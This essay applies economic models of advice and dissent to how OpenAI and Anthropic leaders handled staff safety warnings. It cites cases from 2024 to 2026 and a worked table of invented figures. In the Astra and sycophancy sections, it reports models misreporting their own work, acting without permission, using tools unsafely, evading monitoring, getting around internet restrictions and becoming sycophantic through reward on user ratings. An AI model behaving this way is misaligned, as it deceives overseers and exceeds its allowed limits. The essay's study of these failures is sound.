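Setting the date first fits the lock-in model, in which an announced launch is hard to reverse, but the fallback plan makes reversing it easier. In the earlier example, a leader with a bonus of 2 for launching would launch if the risk was below 0.6. Suppose she also has a safe older version worth 0.8 to the company and gets the bonus whichever version she launches. She will then release the new version only if its risk is below 0.04. Such a plan gives testers a good reason to search, because a bad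 result would change what the company releases.

Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, which may also explain the short test period, since even an unbiased leader would spend less time on a test that she expected to find nothing. Employees complained openly about the schedule at the time, and nobody has claimed that a tester changed a result. The hurry may have done more harm at the next stage. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyze the results. Like Milgrom's buyer, who can absorb only a few facts, a rushed group depends on which results the team shows it first.

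### Testers' doubts and good numbers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the model generally scored well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

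The testers spoke up, so this case is closer to Garfagnini and colleagues' model than to a simple case of yes-men. In that model, a superior has evidence of her own and decides alone when it is strong. The testers had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers.

An unbiased leader could have made the same mistake by trusting the numbers too much. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault. Testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, and, independently, the numbers look good for 50% of the faulty ones and 90% of the sound ones. If the testers are uneasy and the numbers look good, the chance of a fault is 16%. But if the numbers aren't affected by this kind of fault and look good for 90% of faulty and sound updates alike, the chance is 25%. A leader who won't launch if the chance of a fault is 20% or more would launch by mistake if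 she assumed the first case when the second was true.

This matches OpenAI's explanation. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In effect, it had rewarded the model for agreeing with its evaluators, as the boss in Prendergast's theory rewards the worker. A trial that measured whether users liked the model was unlikely to reveal this sycophancy.

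Conformity may still have played a part. A tester who saw the good scores might have softened "this is wrong" to "this feels slightly off," and OpenAI hasn't published what the testers thought before they saw the scores. OpenAI is also describing its own failure, and it has a reason to blame an honest misjudgment rather than commercial pressure. The company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

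### Warnings that met a release schedule

The clearest report of leaders ignoring a warning comes from The New York Times, in an article that DT Next republished. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to messages the newspaper saw, the executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

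OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development.

The executives talked about the schedule and did not address whether the employees were right. In the cheap-talk models, a leader ignores a warning because she thinks the team would have given it whether or not it was true. These executives may instead have believed the warning but decided that the date mattered more, which fits a leader with high stakes or an earlier commitment. Or they may have mentioned the schedule as a polite way to dismiss a warning they didn't believe.

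The employees were asking for more monitoring, which would have given the executives more information about what the models were doing. Refusing it resembles choosing not to run a test, except that the leaders, rather than the team, avoided the information. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the superior may also prefer not to hear bad news, but her reason is to keep her manager working hard. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI's executives had that motive.

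Hindsight makes the case look stronger than it is. Suppose executives at a company overrule 40 staff warnings a year, and one concerns a weakness that later leads to a disaster. Reporters who investigate the disaster will find that warning and have little reason to look for the other 39. If most of those were false alarms, the executives' habit of discounting warnings would be easier to defend. But the two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly each time.

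Outsiders who could prove their claims had more success, though not immediately. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way to break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer at first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. Executives can more easily set aside a judgment, such as a worry about poor monitoring, than hard evidence such as a break-in.

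### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which shows that leaders committed to launching don't always ignore their safety teams. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

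The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users." According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

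OpenAI staff found a problem, reported it and got a launch stopped shortly before the company's annual developer conference. The economic models predict this outcome when the team has hard evidence, or when its preferences are close enough to the leader's. Stopping the launch also fits the company's 2025 promise to block launches over problems with an AI model's behavior.

A strongly biased leader might have done the same, because another failure would have been unusually damaging that month. The Hugging Face attack was still under investigation, and OpenAI had just paused training after another model got around its internet restrictions. In the launch example, a bonus of 2.5 gives the leader a threshold of 0.7, so she ignores the team's warnings, which imply an average risk of 0.6. If the loss from a harmful launch rises from 4 to 9 and her bonus stays the same, her threshold falls to 0.35.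 The team reports as honestly as before but becomes more cautious, and warns when the risk is above 0.1. Its warnings then imply an average risk of 0.55, so she acts on all of them.

OpenAI also lost less by holding back 6.1 than it would have by giving up a product altogether. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It was also better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests.

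OpenAI therefore released a model with a version of one fault that had helped to stop its predecessor's launch. The quoted results compare 6.2 with GPT-6, not with 6.1, so the fault may be much milder than it was in 6.1. OpenAI says that it also strengthened its monitoring and containment. In Che and colleagues' model, a team may recommend a launch with mitigations because the leader would reject a further delay, but a team that thought the mitigations were good enough would make the same recommendation. OpenAI published the unfavorable results, which counts against the idea that it hides whatever might look bad.

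In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a delay before the shelving as possibly the first time a leading AI company had slowed its own model over cybersecurity concerns. Later that month, OpenAI said many workloads would stay paused until they met a new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which insisted its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

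Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Both companies gave up time they could have used to compete. Nobody has published what their safety staff recommended, so the leaders may have followed advice, overruled it or acted before receiving any.

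### Three dismissals and two explanations

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once and not only in their work with outside evaluators. In an internal memo quoted by KJZZ, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers called the stated reasons a pretext. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak said he had heard something similar, with no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email, but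 that she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it.

dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Korbak says he had repeatedly warned about losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. If so, he hadn't kept his concerns to himself. In a joint letter that Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes, the three wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly." This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI had tolerated dissent, because it comes from people with a reason to criticize the company.

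They also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The firings could have this effect even if OpenAI's explanation is true. Suppose a tester values his job 20 times as much as helping to stop a dangerous launch. He will keep quiet if he thinks a warning carries more than a 5% chance of dismissal. If a company that retaliates dismisses one critic in ten, he will keep quiet if he thinks his company is more likely than not to be one that retaliates. He has to judge this from rumors and what he can observe, so a company that fires someone for good reasons it can't reveal may still discourage warnings.

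The dispute is mainly about who may talk to outsiders. Every company restricts what its staff can share, and one preparing to go public might enforce its rules more strictly. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI's agreement with METR the following month counts against that fear, although it doesn't show why the company fired them.

### Signing together and leaving alone

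After the Hugging Face attack in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The loyalty model predicts this kind of joint dissent, and the number of signatories also makes it hard to dismiss them all.

But the attack itself may explain the letter, and signing was less risky than objecting to an employer's next product. The Irish Times reported that by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Leaders learn little from a signature that has no consequences for the signer, for the same reason that they learn little from cheap talk.

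People give up more when they resign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who left OpenAI within a few months in 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up his shares so that he could criticize the company. Career concerns can explain why people speak when they leave, since they no longer depend on the leader's opinion. But Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, said he had argued with the leadership about its priorities "for quite some time" before he left, so his departure made an old disagreement public.

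People also resign for reasons largely unrelated to a launch. Scripps News reported two departures in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to make sure an organization's values guided its actions. Neither said that leaders had ignored a particular risk estimate.

People who leave, whatever their reasons, can no longer disagree internally. In Che and Kartik's model, the like-minded advisers who remain search less for evidence, so the leader may receive fewer warnings even though nobody has become less honest.

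### Fears about models that nobody has released

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Employees told her they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the danger. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, but that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

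The companies hadn't released these models, so there was no launch decision to compare with the warnings. If employees want more caution than their leaders do, they have a reason to exaggerate to reporters as well as to their bosses, but they may also be saying exactly what they believe.

The fears also partly match what the leaders were saying. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called two days earlier for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. A yes-man could agree with Pachocki without having private doubts, but would be less likely to call the executives out of touch. An anonymous source, however, can do so at little risk.

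### Suppressed warnings or ignored ones

In nearly all these cases, the staff's concerns reached the leaders. Employees complained about the schedule in 2024, testers expressed doubts in 2025, and two people emailed executives about monitoring in 2026. This favors the models in which a leader hears a warning and discounts or overrides it. Prendergast's model and the basic career-concern models instead predict reports milder than what the staff believe. Public accounts contain no clear example of a safety team signing a risk estimate lower than its members believed was right.

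But such an example would be very hard to find. An employee whose warning had no effect has a grievance and perhaps an email to show a reporter, while one who softened his own report could only expose his own misconduct. If every employee did this, perhaps none of them knows that the others did too. Companies also like to publicize the warnings they heeded. The table uses invented figures to show how this could distort the public's view.

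| What happened after a team found a serious problem | Actual cases | Chance that the public finds out | Cases the public knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team softened or hid the finding | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| The team warned and the leaders ignored it | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| The team warned and the leaders acted | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Suppressed findings make up 60% of the actual cases but only 13% of the known ones. Someone who relied on news reports would conclude that leaders ignore warnings and would recommend giving safety teams more power. That would help in 30 of the 100 cases, but not in the 60 where the team never sent a clear warning.

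Some evidence suggests that people have kept quiet about their concerns. Connor Leahy, who works for the AI regulation lobbying group ControlAI, told The New York Times that people had long avoided speaking publicly for fear of seeming too alarmist. He was describing public statements, and his organization benefits when more people speak out. Former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged in a court filing, described in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, that departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep shares they had already earned. Such agreements would hide ignored warnings as well as suppressed ones, so few public disputes at a company don't necessarily mean that its staff agree.

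The same difficulty affects comparisons between companies. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, but that may be because it leaks more than its rivals. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that poor security was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, but added that other AI companies weren't much better.

When executives ignore an employee's warnings for months, the employee may also begin to suppress later ones, having less reason to investigate the next problem or write it up. The early emails would then fit the models of an overconfident or committed leader, while the later silence would fit Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a subordinate stops searching because his boss will overrule him.

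### Records that would settle the disputes

Private estimates would help an investigator check the signed reports. For the warnings about monitoring, the investigator would need every safety concern that staff sent to executives over a year or more, including those that turned out to be wrong, along with the replies and any action that followed. If executives dismissed accurate and inaccurate concerns equally often, they were probably not judging the warnings on their merits.

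For the 2024 launch, the most useful record would be a list of tests the team wanted to run but dropped for lack of time. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it would be the date when safety staff first recommended holding the model back. If they did so before any executive showed doubts, they weren't following the leader's opinion. Results for 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests would show how much OpenAI fixed before it launched the second model.

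Judging the dismissals requires comparing the people dismissed with others who broke the same rules. Suppose twelve employees had mishandled information in similar ways, and the company dismissed only the three who were outspoken about safety. A random choice of three employees would have picked exactly those three once in 220 times. If the company had dismissed all twelve, its explanation would be much easier to believe.

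After the Hugging Face attack, which was a public disaster, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood, examine related internal records. To find suppressed warnings, investigators would also need to examine records from launches that seemed to go well and drew no complaints.
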